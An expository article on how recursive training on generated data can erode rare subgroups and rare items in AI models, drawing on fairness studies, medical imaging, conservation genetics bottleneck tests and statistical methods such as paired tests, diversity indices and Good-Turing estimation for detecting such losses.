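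Accuracy would also have been a bad guide to choosing a training procedure. On the coloured digits, classifiers trained on their predecessors' labels were 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those trained on labels from the original labelling model, because the former adapted as the images changed. They were also considerably less fair, with a difference of 0.6 on a fairness scale from 0 to 1 for one of the two digit sets. Part of this difference may have the same cause as the closing gap in the few-shot biographies, since classifiers close to chance have little room to favour any group.

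### Mixed results when the original data stays

Developers usually keep their human data, and results are less uniform when they do. In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), each classifier trained on the original images plus generated images from up to three recent generations. The researchers divided every class into subgroups, such as digits of different colours, but did not give the models the subgroup labels. They ran each experiment three times.

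On coloured digits, accuracy improved over ten generations for most of the five types of network. The worst-performing subgroups also improved in the two larger networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, but did noticeably worse in the three smaller ones. When the researchers distributed the colours unevenly from the start, accuracy again improved, but this time the subgroups did substantially worse in VGG-19 and improved in AlexNet, one of the smaller networks.

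Results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, were the opposite. The researchers merged its 100 categories into 20 classes with five subgroups each. Accuracy often fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network, while accuracy gaps between subgroups narrowed. VGG-19, for example, became less accurate overall but more even across subgroups. When the networks had already trained on a larger image collection, more of them declined in both accuracy and fairness.

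The researchers conjecture that larger networks resist bias better, but VGG-19's decline on the unevenly coloured digits does not fit this well. VGG-19 also gave opposite results on two versions of such a simple dataset, which suggests that three runs may be too few to separate a pattern from chance. The study does show that adding generated data can improve the average and the weakest subgroups' results at the same time.

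### A stable share with a shrinking core

Even a separate figure for each group can mislead, because it is also an average. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, showed this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes and accessories. They treated bags as the rare category and added random noise to some of the synthetic data between generations. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original value.

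Noise can move an image into a category or out of it, and the change in the category's share is the difference between the two flows:

$$\text{change in share} = P(\text{moves in}) - P(\text{moves out}).$$

Distorted pictures of other items crossed the boundary and counted as bags. The noise also made typical bags less typical, and few distorted pictures of other items looked typical enough to replace them. Similarly, a model might label as many recipes "injera" as before while more and more of them describe ordinary pancakes. The researchers added the noise deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often this happens without added noise.

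### Synthetic census records

In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic records from the American Community Survey, a large United States household survey, and reported figures by group. They used nearly 490,000 real records from five states, with about ten times as many white people as black people. They tested only one generation of synthetic data, which is one step of the repeated training loop.

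The researchers tried 14 combinations of method and settings, many of which add random noise to protect privacy. In all 14, the synthetic records matched the real ones less closely for black people than for white people. With the AIM method at a moderate privacy setting, the average distance between the real and synthetic distributions was about 2 points for white people and 8 for black people.

They then trained a classifier on the synthetic records to predict whether a person had a high income, and compared it with one trained on real records. They scored both classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high-income person above a random low-income person. They also tried fitting a separate generator to each of four groups instead of one to everybody. The table gives the loss in AUROC from using synthetic data, in percentage points, for three of the 14 settings.

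| Method | Generators | Everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, weak privacy | One | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| AIM, weak privacy | Four | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| PrivBayes, weak privacy | One | 1.67 | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| PrivBayes, weak privacy | Four | 1.07 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 3.41 | 2.82 |
| MST, no privacy noise | One | 9.40 | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |
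| MST, no privacy noise | Four | 8.97 | 7.29 | 12.69 | 16.17 | 11.43 |

Separate generators improved the overall figure in 12 of the 14 settings. White men gained in all 12, but black men did worse in nine. All four groups gained only in the other three. A developer who adopted separate generators because the overall figure improved would usually have made results worse for black men.

In the MST example, three of the four groups did worse while the overall AUROC improved. This was possible only because the overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the group figures. It also compares people from different groups, such as a high-income white woman with a low-income black man, and better rankings across groups can outweigh worse ones within them.

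The group measures also gave conflicting results. With the same MST method, separate generators reduced the distance between the synthetic and real records of black men from 16.0 to 6.9, but the loss in AUROC for black men doubled. A developer who checked only the distance would have concluded that black men had benefited. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate generators still missed some information that mattered for predicting income.

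Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, point out that neural generators of tabular data can distort individual columns even when the data as a whole seems about as useful as before. When they retrained one such generator on its own output three times, its values for people's capital gains became concentrated in an ever narrower range.

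### Medical images and compressed networks

Researchers had found similar problems before recursive training attracted much attention. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined models that detect disease in X-rays. The paper uses "hidden stratification" to refer to important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish.

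One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 38 of the 643, about 6%, but roughly a third of those the model missed. Another model, for detecting collapsed lungs, had an AUROC of 0.87 overall. Its AUROC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, but only 0.77 for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, and the model did worse without one because it had apparently learned to detect the drain.

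A model does not always do worst on the smallest subgroup. In a set of limb X-rays, the model did very well on scans that showed metal implants (0.98), although these were only 11% of the abnormal scans. It did poorly on scans that showed degenerative joint disease (0.76), which were 43%. Implants are easy to see, while joint disease is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the joint disease scans as abnormal.

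These gaps also vary in size by task. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found differences of under 2% between demographic groups in a skin-image task. In detecting retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the rate of missed cases differed by 43% between two age groups but by only 3% between men and women. Checking one attribute can therefore give false reassurance about another. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also points out that important failures do not always follow the categories developers have available.

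Research on compression is closer to recursive training than the medical studies are, because it compares a model with its successor rather than comparing groups at one moment. Developers often prune a network, removing many of its connections to make it smaller and cheaper to run. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports that networks can lose a large share of their connections with almost no change in average accuracy. The damage is concentrated in a limited set of images, which are also harder for people to classify.

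*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) examined which images pruning affected most, using a network that identified blond hair in CelebA photographs. A disproportionate number of them had attributes that were rare in the training data. This resembles the loss of the tail in recursive training, but it results from a smaller network rather than a finite sample. The offsetting shifts in stereotyping in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* are a similar case in language models.

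### How often averages and groups part

Only the biography and census experiments allow a count of how often a group measure got worse while the average improved. The average improved in 20 of their 34 comparisons. A group measure got worse in 17 of those 20, with the gender gap widening in eight biography models and black men losing accuracy in nine census settings. These counts don't show how often this happens in ordinary development, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected differences between groups, and several comparisons use nearly the same method. A wider gap is also weaker evidence of harm than a fall in a group's own score.

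These cases suggest that a model's average score and its score on a group tend to diverge when the model relies on a clue that works for most cases but fails for the group. A chest drain is a good clue to a collapsed lung in 80% of cases. If most nurses in the data are women, gender is a useful clue to who is a nurse, and a model that relies on it more heavily can become more accurate overall while misclassifying more male nurses. Recursive training can strengthen such a clue if each model slightly exaggerates it in the text used to train the next.

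Average and minority-group results are also more likely to diverge while the overall damage is mild. Once a lineage has deteriorated badly, as in the face experiments, accuracy falls for every group, so the average falls too. Differences between groups may even shrink. In the experiments where groups and averages improved together, such as those with AIM's census records and the larger networks on evenly coloured digits, the generated data was apparently good enough to help the weaker groups too.

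None of these experiments shows a group vanishing from a lineage while accuracy on a fixed test rises. With CelebA, the minority faces vanished as accuracy fell. With the biographies, accuracy rose, but the data still included both women and men.

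## How geneticists detect a past bottleneck

In the experiments with biographies and faces, researchers could measure every generation. Someone who has only the latest model must work out from its output what earlier models could produce. Conservation geneticists face the same problem with living animals, because they can count surviving alleles but not lost ones. They have developed tests that look for signs of a past bottleneck in the surviving alleles alone.

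### The heterozygosity-excess test

Because rare alleles disappear before heterozygosity falls much, a population that has recently shrunk has more heterozygosity than its remaining number of alleles would lead a geneticist to expect. Cornuet and Luikart (1996), in *Description and power analysis of two tests for detecting recent population bottlenecks*, turned this excess into a test. It uses DNA from a sample of animals at several loci, which are places in the genome where alleles can differ, and has four steps:

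1. Count the different alleles at each locus.
2. Calculate the observed heterozygosity from the allele frequencies.
3. Simulate many populations of constant size with the same number of alleles in a sample of the same size, and average their heterozygosity.
4. Check whether the observed value exceeds this average at more loci than chance would explain.

The third step assumes mutation-drift equilibrium, the state in which new mutations replace alleles as fast as drift removes them. *BOTTLENECK*, by Piry, Luikart and Cornuet, describes a program that does the calculation. In its simplest version, the program simulates the family tree of the sampled gene copies and adds mutations one at a time until it reaches the observed number of alleles.

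The ten mice with four coat-colour alleles have a heterozygosity of 0.574 in this test, rather than 0.545, because geneticists calculate the probability that two different copies from the sample carry different alleles. This is close to the 0.588 expected for four alleles among twenty copies, so nothing looks unusual. If the storm removes alleles C and D, and the population grows back to ten mice with twelve copies of A and eight of B, heterozygosity falls to 0.505, but the expected value for two alleles is only 0.282. The excess suggests that the population used to have more alleles.

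One locus is not enough to detect a bottleneck, because a locus with two alleles in a stable population would have a heterozygosity of 0.505 or more about 14% of the time. At equilibrium, each locus is about as likely to show an excess of heterozygosity as a deficit, so the probability that all ten loci in a sample of ten would show an excess by chance is about 1 in 1,000.

The excess is temporary, since new mutations gradually supply new rare alleles until the smaller population reaches its own equilibrium. *Naturally rare versus newly rare* (Garrick, Kajdacsi and colleagues, 2015) cites two estimates of how long it lasts. Cornuet and Luikart estimate that a bottleneck is likely to be detectable for 0.25 to 2.5 times $2N_e$ generations, where $N_e$ is the effective population size during the bottleneck. For an effective size of 50, that is 25 to 250 generations. The other estimate comes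 from simulations in *Reliability of genetic bottleneck tests for detecting recent population declines* (Peery, Kirby and colleagues, 2012), where the test had very little power after about ten generations.

The result also depends on how mutation works. Most of these studies use microsatellites, stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. A mutation there often adds or removes a single repeat, which can recreate an existing allele. A population therefore needs more mutations to reach the same number of alleles than under the simplest assumption, that every mutation creates a new allele, and its expected heterozygosity is higher. A geneticist who assumes too few single-repeat mutations will set the expected heterozygosity too low and may see an excess where there is none.

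### The M-ratio

The M-ratio uses the lengths of microsatellite alleles. If $k$ is the number of different alleles at a locus and $r$ is the number of possible lengths from the shortest allele to the longest, then

$$M = \frac{k}{r}.$$

Suppose a locus has alleles of every length from 10 to 19 repeats. Both $k$ and $r$ are 10, so $M$ is 1. If a bottleneck removes four rare alleles from the middle of this range, $k$ falls to 6 but $r$ stays at 10, because the range shrinks only if the shortest or longest allele disappears. $M$ therefore falls to 0.6. Geneticists average $M$ over several loci and often treat an average below 0.68 as a sign of a bottleneck. Alternatively, they simulate stable populations to find a suitable threshold.

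Mutations fill the gaps slowly, so a low M-ratio can last longer than a heterozygosity excess. Garrick and colleagues report two estimates of when the M-ratio works best. Peery and colleagues put it at about 10 to 50 generations after a bottleneck, and the geneticists who designed the ratio put it at up to 100 or more. *Disease and freeways drive genetic change in urban bobcat populations* gives an example from bobcats near Los Angeles, which had an outbreak of mange from 2002 to 2005. The study found a heterozygosity excess in samples from 2004 to 2008 and a low M-ratio in samples from 2004 to 2012.

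The M-ratio also depends on assumptions about mutation. *The number of markers and samples needed for detecting bottlenecks* (Hoban, Gaggiotti and Bertorelle, 2013) reports Peery and colleagues' finding that both tests can have high error rates under the wrong mutation model, especially one that underestimates how common single-repeat mutations are.

### How often the tests miss a decline

Hoban and colleagues simulated populations sampled ten generations after their effective size fell from 2,500 to 100. With eight microsatellites, a typical number in published studies, the excess test detected the decline 47% of the time and the M-ratio 24%. With 50 microsatellites, these figures rose to 97% and 69%. Doubling the number of microsatellites helped at least as much as tripling the number of animals. When the population fell only to 500, the M-ratio had little power regardless of the number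 of microsatellites.

Recovery made a decline harder to detect. In simulations with 16 microsatellites, the population stayed at 100 for ten generations and then returned to full size. Five generations after the recovery, the excess test detected the bottleneck 62% of the time and the M-ratio did so 41% of the time. After forty generations, the rates were 44% and 23%. The M-ratio lost a larger share of its power, so it does not always remain useful for longer than the excess test, which still worked nearly half the time well after ten generations.

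A negative result is therefore weak evidence that no bottleneck occurred. Hoban and colleagues also simulated a 95% decline like those of the butternut, a North American tree devastated by a fungal disease. With ten microsatellites, the excess test detected the decline only 26% of the time, and the M-ratio detected it 16% of the time.

In studies of wild populations, the two tests often disagree. *Assessment of genetic diversity, population structure, and gene flow of tigers* (Thapa, Manandhar and colleagues, 2018) reports on 78 tigers across lowland Nepal, identified from droppings by their DNA at eight microsatellites. Farms and settlements had replaced much of the tigers' forest over the previous two centuries. The M-ratio averaged 0.29, far below the 0.68 threshold, and indicated a bottleneck in all three subpopulations. The excess test was significant in only one, Chitwan, and only under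 the assumption that every mutation creates a new allele.

Thapa and colleagues suggest that the excess test may be weaker when a population was very diverse before its decline, or may work best for milder and more recent declines. They conclude that at least one bottleneck occurred. The history of the forest makes that likely, but the excess test adds little support. It gave one significant result (*P* = 0.03) across three subpopulations and three mutation models, and that result came from a model that fits microsatellites poorly.

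The two tests gave similarly conflicting results for Galápagos giant tortoises. Sailors and other hunters killed up to 200,000 of them within two centuries, or about eight tortoise generations. Garrick and colleagues found a low M-ratio in all 15 populations they examined, but a clear heterozygosity excess in only two.

*High and Distinct Range-Edge Genetic Diversity despite Local Bottlenecks* (Assis, Coelho and colleagues, 2013) tested 23 kelp populations along the Portuguese coast for bottlenecks. The excess test detected none, but the M-ratio indicated bottlenecks at three southern sites. Divers had found no kelp at two of these sites in 2008, but it had returned by 2010, when the researchers took their samples.

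The southern kelp was nevertheless more diverse than the northern kelp. Assis and colleagues suggest that it may once have been even more diverse, and that some alleles disappeared before anyone recorded them. They call this problem "shifting genetic baselines". The same problem could arise with a model, which might produce a wide variety of text and still have lost much of what its predecessors could produce.

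The tests can also indicate a bottleneck where none occurred. *High variance in reproductive success generates a false signature of a genetic bottleneck in populations of constant size* uses simulations to study one cause, in which a few animals produce most of the young. Losses of genetic diversity are easy to detect when older samples exist, such as museum specimens, according to the same study.

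### The black-capped vireo

The black-capped vireo, a small songbird that breeds in Texas and Oklahoma, lost much of its habitat in the twentieth century. When the United States listed it as endangered, its breeding population in the country was an estimated 190 pairs. A 2008 genetic study of living birds nevertheless found little evidence of a strong bottleneck.

Some of the same researchers then studied museum specimens. For *Birds in space and time*, Athrey, Barr and colleagues (2012) cut tiny pieces of skin from the toes of 60 vireos collected between 1900 and 1915 and compared their DNA at nine microsatellites with that of modern birds from the same three areas.

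The museum birds had 133 different alleles. The modern sample included more birds but had only 124 of these alleles and no others. The table gives the average number of alleles per locus, adjusted for differences in sample size, and the heterozygosity in each area.

| Area | Alleles per locus, museum birds | Modern birds | Change | Heterozygosity, museum birds | Modern birds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
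| Kerr | 8.72 | 6.75 | −23% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −11% |
| Bexar | 9.56 | 6.51 | −32% | 0.91 | 0.79 | −13% |
| Oklahoma | 8.44 | 6.00 | −29% | 0.89 | 0.75 | −16% |

The number of alleles fell about twice as much as heterozygosity in percentage terms. Athrey and colleagues think heterozygosity also fell because the populations stayed small for many generations. The losses within each area were much larger than the overall loss of 7%, partly because an allele that disappeared from one area could survive in another. The overall figure is also not adjusted for the larger modern sample.

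The researchers compared museum birds collected in Kerr County in 1900, 1910 and 1915 and found no significant differences among the years, so the later drop is unlikely to have been an ordinary fluctuation. However, the nine alleles may not all be extinct. A sample of 84 birds, the number of modern birds in the table, would miss an allele with a frequency of 1% about 18% of the time.

With samples from both periods, Athrey and colleagues could also estimate when the decline happened. They simulated 11 possible histories and compared each with the real data. The best match was a fall in effective size from 5,000 to about 450, roughly 67 generations before 2005. That points to the 1930s, when drought and dust storms struck the region, although the plausible range runs from about 1920 to 1970. Such an old, moderate decline is difficult to detect from living birds alone, which may explain the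 earlier negative result.

Older samples can also provide evidence against a suspected bottleneck. *Maintenance of Genetic Diversity Despite Population Fluctuations in the Lesser Prairie-Chicken* reports mixed results from bottleneck tests on another North American bird. The researchers concluded that there had been no recent bottleneck, partly because diversity had apparently held steady between two sampling periods.

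### What carries over to models

Even the tests that need no older sample use both the number of alleles and their frequencies or lengths at several loci. A single summary number would not be enough, because among the mice, for example, a heterozygosity of 0.505 is surprisingly high with two alleles but slightly low with four. An average benchmark score contains neither the number of items a model can produce nor their frequencies, so these tests cannot use it.

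A developer could count the items in a model's output and calculate their heterozygosity, but the excess test compares that value with the one expected at equilibrium, and a lineage of models has no known equilibrium. Its first training set comes from people, not from a long balance between mutation and drift. Later generations may differ in sample size, filters and decoding settings, and nothing adds new items at a steady rate.

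Applying the test anyway could falsely indicate a bottleneck. The human biographies that Proskurina and colleagues used were spread almost evenly across 28 professions, which gives a heterozygosity of 0.96. If every mutation created a new allele, a population at equilibrium with 28 alleles in a sample of that size would have a heterozygosity of about 0.75, so the test would show a large excess before the lineage had lost any diversity.

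The test could also miss a real loss, because it assumes that no allele has an advantage. If alleles C and D disappear through sharpening instead of drift, and the same process leaves nineteen copies of A and one of B, heterozygosity is 0.10, well below the expected 0.282. The test would then show a deficit even though the same two alleles are gone. Low-temperature decoding could have this effect on a model's output. The M-ratio is even harder to apply to model output, because most items, such as kinds of bread, have no natural order in which a gap could appear.

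The comparison with museum birds avoids these problems. It does not assume equilibrium or depend on a theory of how new items arise, and it can detect a loss whether drift or selection caused it. It also shows which items are missing, whereas the other tests can only suggest that something is missing. Anyone who kept the original data can make the same comparison for a model.

For example, a developer who kept the 1,000 human bread recipes could list every kind of bread in them and look for each one in the model's output. The sample of output should be much larger than the archive, perhaps 10,000 recipes, so that a rare kind of bread is unlikely to be missing by chance. The developer could also compare two batches of human recipes, as the researchers did with the three sets of Kerr County birds, to see how much difference chance produces. This method would not detect the loss of a kind of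 bread that was never in the archive.

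## Measurements that can detect the loss in AI models

The museum birds could reveal lost alleles because the specimens stayed the same while the living population changed. The same can be done for a lineage of models with a reference set, a fixed sample of original data that the developer keeps out of training and uses to test every generation. A random sample may contain very little from a small group, so the developer also needs to stratify the set by dividing the data into groups and taking enough items from each.

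### How many questions a group needs

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about injera correctly and its successor answers 70%. If the two models take different tests, the number of injera questions each test needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Setting $z_1 = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_2 = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of this size. With these values, each model must be tested on about 290 questions.

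If injera questions make up 1% of a random test, the test needs about 29,000 questions to include 290 of them. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) derives the same rule for audits of AI systems, where a guarantee for a group with 1% of the cases requires a hundred times as many cases as an audit of that group alone. A stratified set avoids the extra questions because the developer can collect the 290 directly.

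Existing tests often have too few cases to detect a loss in a small subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026) examines clinical risk models in 78 patient subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest, uninsured black patients, had 30. By the formula above, two samples of 30 would reliably reveal a fall from 80% only if it went to about 47% or lower. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a disparity of 0.15 in a subgroup and confirmed it in about 95% of runs when the subgroup had 120 members, but in only 9% when it had five. The paper recommends treating an unconfirmed disparity as unresolved, because a small sample cannot show that a group is doing well.

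Checking many groups also increases the number of questions needed for each one. With 20 groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the groups keeps the overall risk to 5%, but each group then needs about 550 questions instead of 290.

### Comparing answers question by question

Giving both models the same questions reduces these numbers. The variance of the difference on one question is then

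$$\sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. This variance replaces the bracket in the formula for $n$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, about 147 questions are enough to detect the fall from 80% to 70%.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction would be larger for a parent and child in a lineage if they are more alike than two models on a leaderboard, as they may be. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of multiplying the sample size from a calculator for unpaired tests by $1-\rho$. With three of the five calculators and formulas Kotawala checked, this gives about half the number of questions needed.

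Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about a decline. With 147 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the successor would typically get about 22 questions wrong that its parent got right, and 7 right that its parent got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 29 changes would be equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The chance of 22 or more being from right to wrong would be about 0.4%.

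Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this test to compressed language models. They first ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions. Rounding differences alone changed the result on 1.3% of the questions, even at temperature zero. A few changed results are therefore not a sign of loss unless most of them change from correct to incorrect.

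The researchers also compared ways of combining several benchmarks. A pooled test adds up all the changed answers and works best when a model declines on every benchmark. A "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of decline and uses simulation to check whether chance could have produced such an extreme result. It works best when only one benchmark is affected, so it suits a search for loss in one group. For example, one compressed model scored only 0.11 points lower overall, a decline that was not significant on the pooled test (*P* = 0.21) but was on the max drop test (*P* = 0.014). Since the researchers tested 17 altered or rerun models, one result at this level could still be due to chance.

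They also suggest removing questions whose results rarely change, which nearly halved the size of one benchmark. That makes sense for detecting the slight damage that compression causes. It is riskier for a lineage of models, because a model several generations later may lose a fact that the first model always gets right, and the reduced test would no longer include a question about it.

### Diversity indices that give rare items different weights

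Accuracy tests measure whether a model can answer a question about an item, but not how often it produces the item unprompted. Diversity indices measure the variety of unprompted output. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill showed that several common indices belong to one family:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The order $q$ determines how much rare items count. At $q = 0$, every item counts equally and $D_0$ is richness. As $q$ approaches 1, the formula approaches $e^{-\sum p_i \ln p_i}$, the exponential of the entropy. At $q = 2$, it is $1/\sum p_i^2$, which equals $1/(1-H)$, where $H$ is heterozygosity. Each result is an effective number of items, the number of equally common items that would be just as diverse.

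Suppose a model produces each of ten common items 9.9% of the time and each of a hundred rare items 0.01% of the time. The table compares losing all hundred rare items with losing one common item.

| Index | Before | After losing the hundred rare items | After losing one common item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness ($q=0$) | 110 | 10 | 109 |
| Entropy-based ($q=1$) | 10.8 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Heterozygosity-based ($q=2$) | 10.2 | 10 | 9.2 |

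The entropy-based index falls more when a model loses one common item than when it loses all the rare ones. A developer who reports diversity at several orders can distinguish the two cases.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied the entropy-based index to 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked the models to write about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. In most model families, newer versions made more diverse claims than older ones. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with at least 3,110 for the top web pages from a Google search.

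This is good evidence against a general narrowing of models' output during those years. But the index gives little weight to rare claims, and the researchers deliberately chose well-documented topics, so the result does not show whether rare knowledge survived. The average also hid differences between countries. For topics from five of the eight countries checked, the models reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the same index to study groups of models that train on their combined output.

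### Estimating what a sample has missed

Richness is the most sensitive of these indices to rare items, but it is also the hardest to measure. A developer needs about $3/p$ outputs for a 95% chance of seeing an item with frequency $p$, since the chance of missing it in that many outputs is about $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. If 2 in 1,000 of a model's recipes are for injera, the developer needs about 1,500 recipes to find one. An item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 outputs. For an 80% chance of detecting that an item's frequency has fallen from $p$ to $p/2$, the developer needs about $47/p$ outputs from each generation.

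Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed from the items that appear only once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If $f_1$ items appear exactly once among $n$ outputs, the Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen items is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Among $n+1$ outputs, an item with probability $p$ appears exactly once with probability $(n+1)\,p(1-p)^n$. Dividing by $n+1$ and summing over all items gives $\sum p(1-p)^n$, the probability that the last output is an item that did not appear in the first $n$.

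Suppose a model writes 1,000 bread recipes of 40 kinds, with 12 kinds appearing once and 6 appearing twice. The kinds not yet seen then have a combined probability of about 1.2%. Ecologists often estimate the number of unseen kinds with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. Here it gives 12 unseen kinds, for a total of 52. This estimate is cautious, because the sample could have missed a large number of extremely rare kinds.

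Wright and colleagues used a related formula to compare models fairly. A sample of a given number of claims covers more of a repetitive model's range than of a varied model's, so comparing equal numbers of claims understates the varied model's diversity. The researchers estimated what fraction of each model's output their sample represented, then reduced the larger samples until these fractions matched.

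*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies Good-Turing estimation to small samples. If ten answers to a question have four different meanings, two of which occur only once, a simple version of the estimate gives $4 \times 10/(10-2) = 5$ possible meanings. This formula divides by zero when every answer has a different meaning, so the paper proposes a hybrid estimator. *Forking* (2026) estimates how often new text continues a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way. Its estimates correctly reflected the difference between common and rare phrases but were too low overall.

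In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems and human diseases language models know. They asked each of nine models for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times, and checked the names against reference works. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But rarely named theorems made up a larger share of GPT-4o's list, and its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

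Those totals are less certain than they look. When the researchers estimated what the rest of their data would contain from a half, a third or a quarter of it, the predictions were accurate. That test extrapolated to at most three times as many additional answers, whereas the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many. The original formula for predicting new items in $t$ times as many additional samples is

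$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \cdots,$$

where $f_s$ is the number of items seen $s$ times. At $t = 100$, one more item in $f_2$ changes the result by 10,000. Li and colleagues used a smoothed version that reduces the later terms, but *UCS* (2026), which uses a similar estimator to choose examples for prompts, also notes how unstable long extrapolations can be. The estimates changed with the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature too, so a comparison between generations has to keep both fixed.

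These estimators can't identify the missing items or show whether an earlier model had them. For that, a developer needs a list to compare with the output. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeatedly asking models to write about a famous physicist. The models chose only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Most of the other physicists are probably not lost, since a model may be able to give detailed information about a physicist it never picks unprompted. A developer should therefore also ask the model about missing items by name.

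### Why counts can hide a loss

Counting also fails when a model smooths, because it may still produce an item at a tiny fraction of its former frequency. In Gilestro's recurrent network, the number of surviving rare items did not even rise consistently as the share of real data increased, although the network was becoming more accurate. Gilestro therefore used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model,

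$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is an item's true frequency and $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the model gives too little probability to things that really occur.

Suppose the model with 110 items reduces the probability of each of the 100 rare ones from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion. All 110 items are still possible, so a complete count would not change, but the divergence would rise from zero to about 0.1.

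Smoothing can also distort the estimates of unseen items. If a deteriorating model invents many bread names, most of them will appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of its unseen variety then rises as the model gets worse. Li and colleagues avoided this by discarding every theorem and disease they could not verify, but doing the same for breads would also discard any real local bread missing from the reference works.

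Gilestro could calculate the divergence because the simulation fixed the true frequencies. Nobody knows the true frequency of every sentence in a human language, but comparing two generations of a model doesn't require it. The divergence equals the log loss minus the entropy of the true distribution, and that entropy is the same for both generations. The difference in their log loss on the same reference text therefore estimates the difference in their divergence. The developer still has to calculate this difference separately for each group. In the example, log loss rises by only 0.1 nats over all items but by 11.5 nats on the rare ones.

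### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

A stratified test covers only the groups that the developer thought of. Slice discovery methods search the test results for other groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset whose error rate exceeds the overall rate by a chosen margin and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret it. Many methods look for such subsets by grouping items that the model represents similarly.

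An automatic search for subgroups can reveal performance gaps that comparisons between labelled groups miss. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested this by adding two artificial features to medical images and labelling only one. Analysis by the labelled feature missed much larger gaps caused by the unlabelled one. The search found subgroups that reflected these hidden gaps, but one of its subgroups matched neither feature.

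Researchers usually test a method by planting weak subsets and checking whether the method finds them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a common score called Precision@10. For each planted subset, the score takes the best-matching discovered group and counts how many of its ten most typical members belong to that subset. Discovered groups that match no planted subset don't affect the score, so a method that found two planted subsets and also returned eighteen meaningless groups could still get a perfect score.

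False discoveries are likely because the search considers so many subsets. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every kind of question, and a method examines 1,000 separate subsets of 50 questions. On average, about one subset will score 60% or lower by chance. Bi and colleagues warn that performance on small groups is hard to estimate, that such groups are easy to find by accident, and that using the same data to find and test a group overstates the evidence. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the weak subsets from one search of language-model results only as candidates. In one of these subsets, questions that shared three features had a 95% error rate. A developer can check such a candidate with new questions of the same kind.

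Once a developer knows which groups a model does badly on, it can train the model to do better on them. Some methods, such as group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), minimise the error of the worst known group. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a group that is left out of this process. They proved that for any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group suffers.

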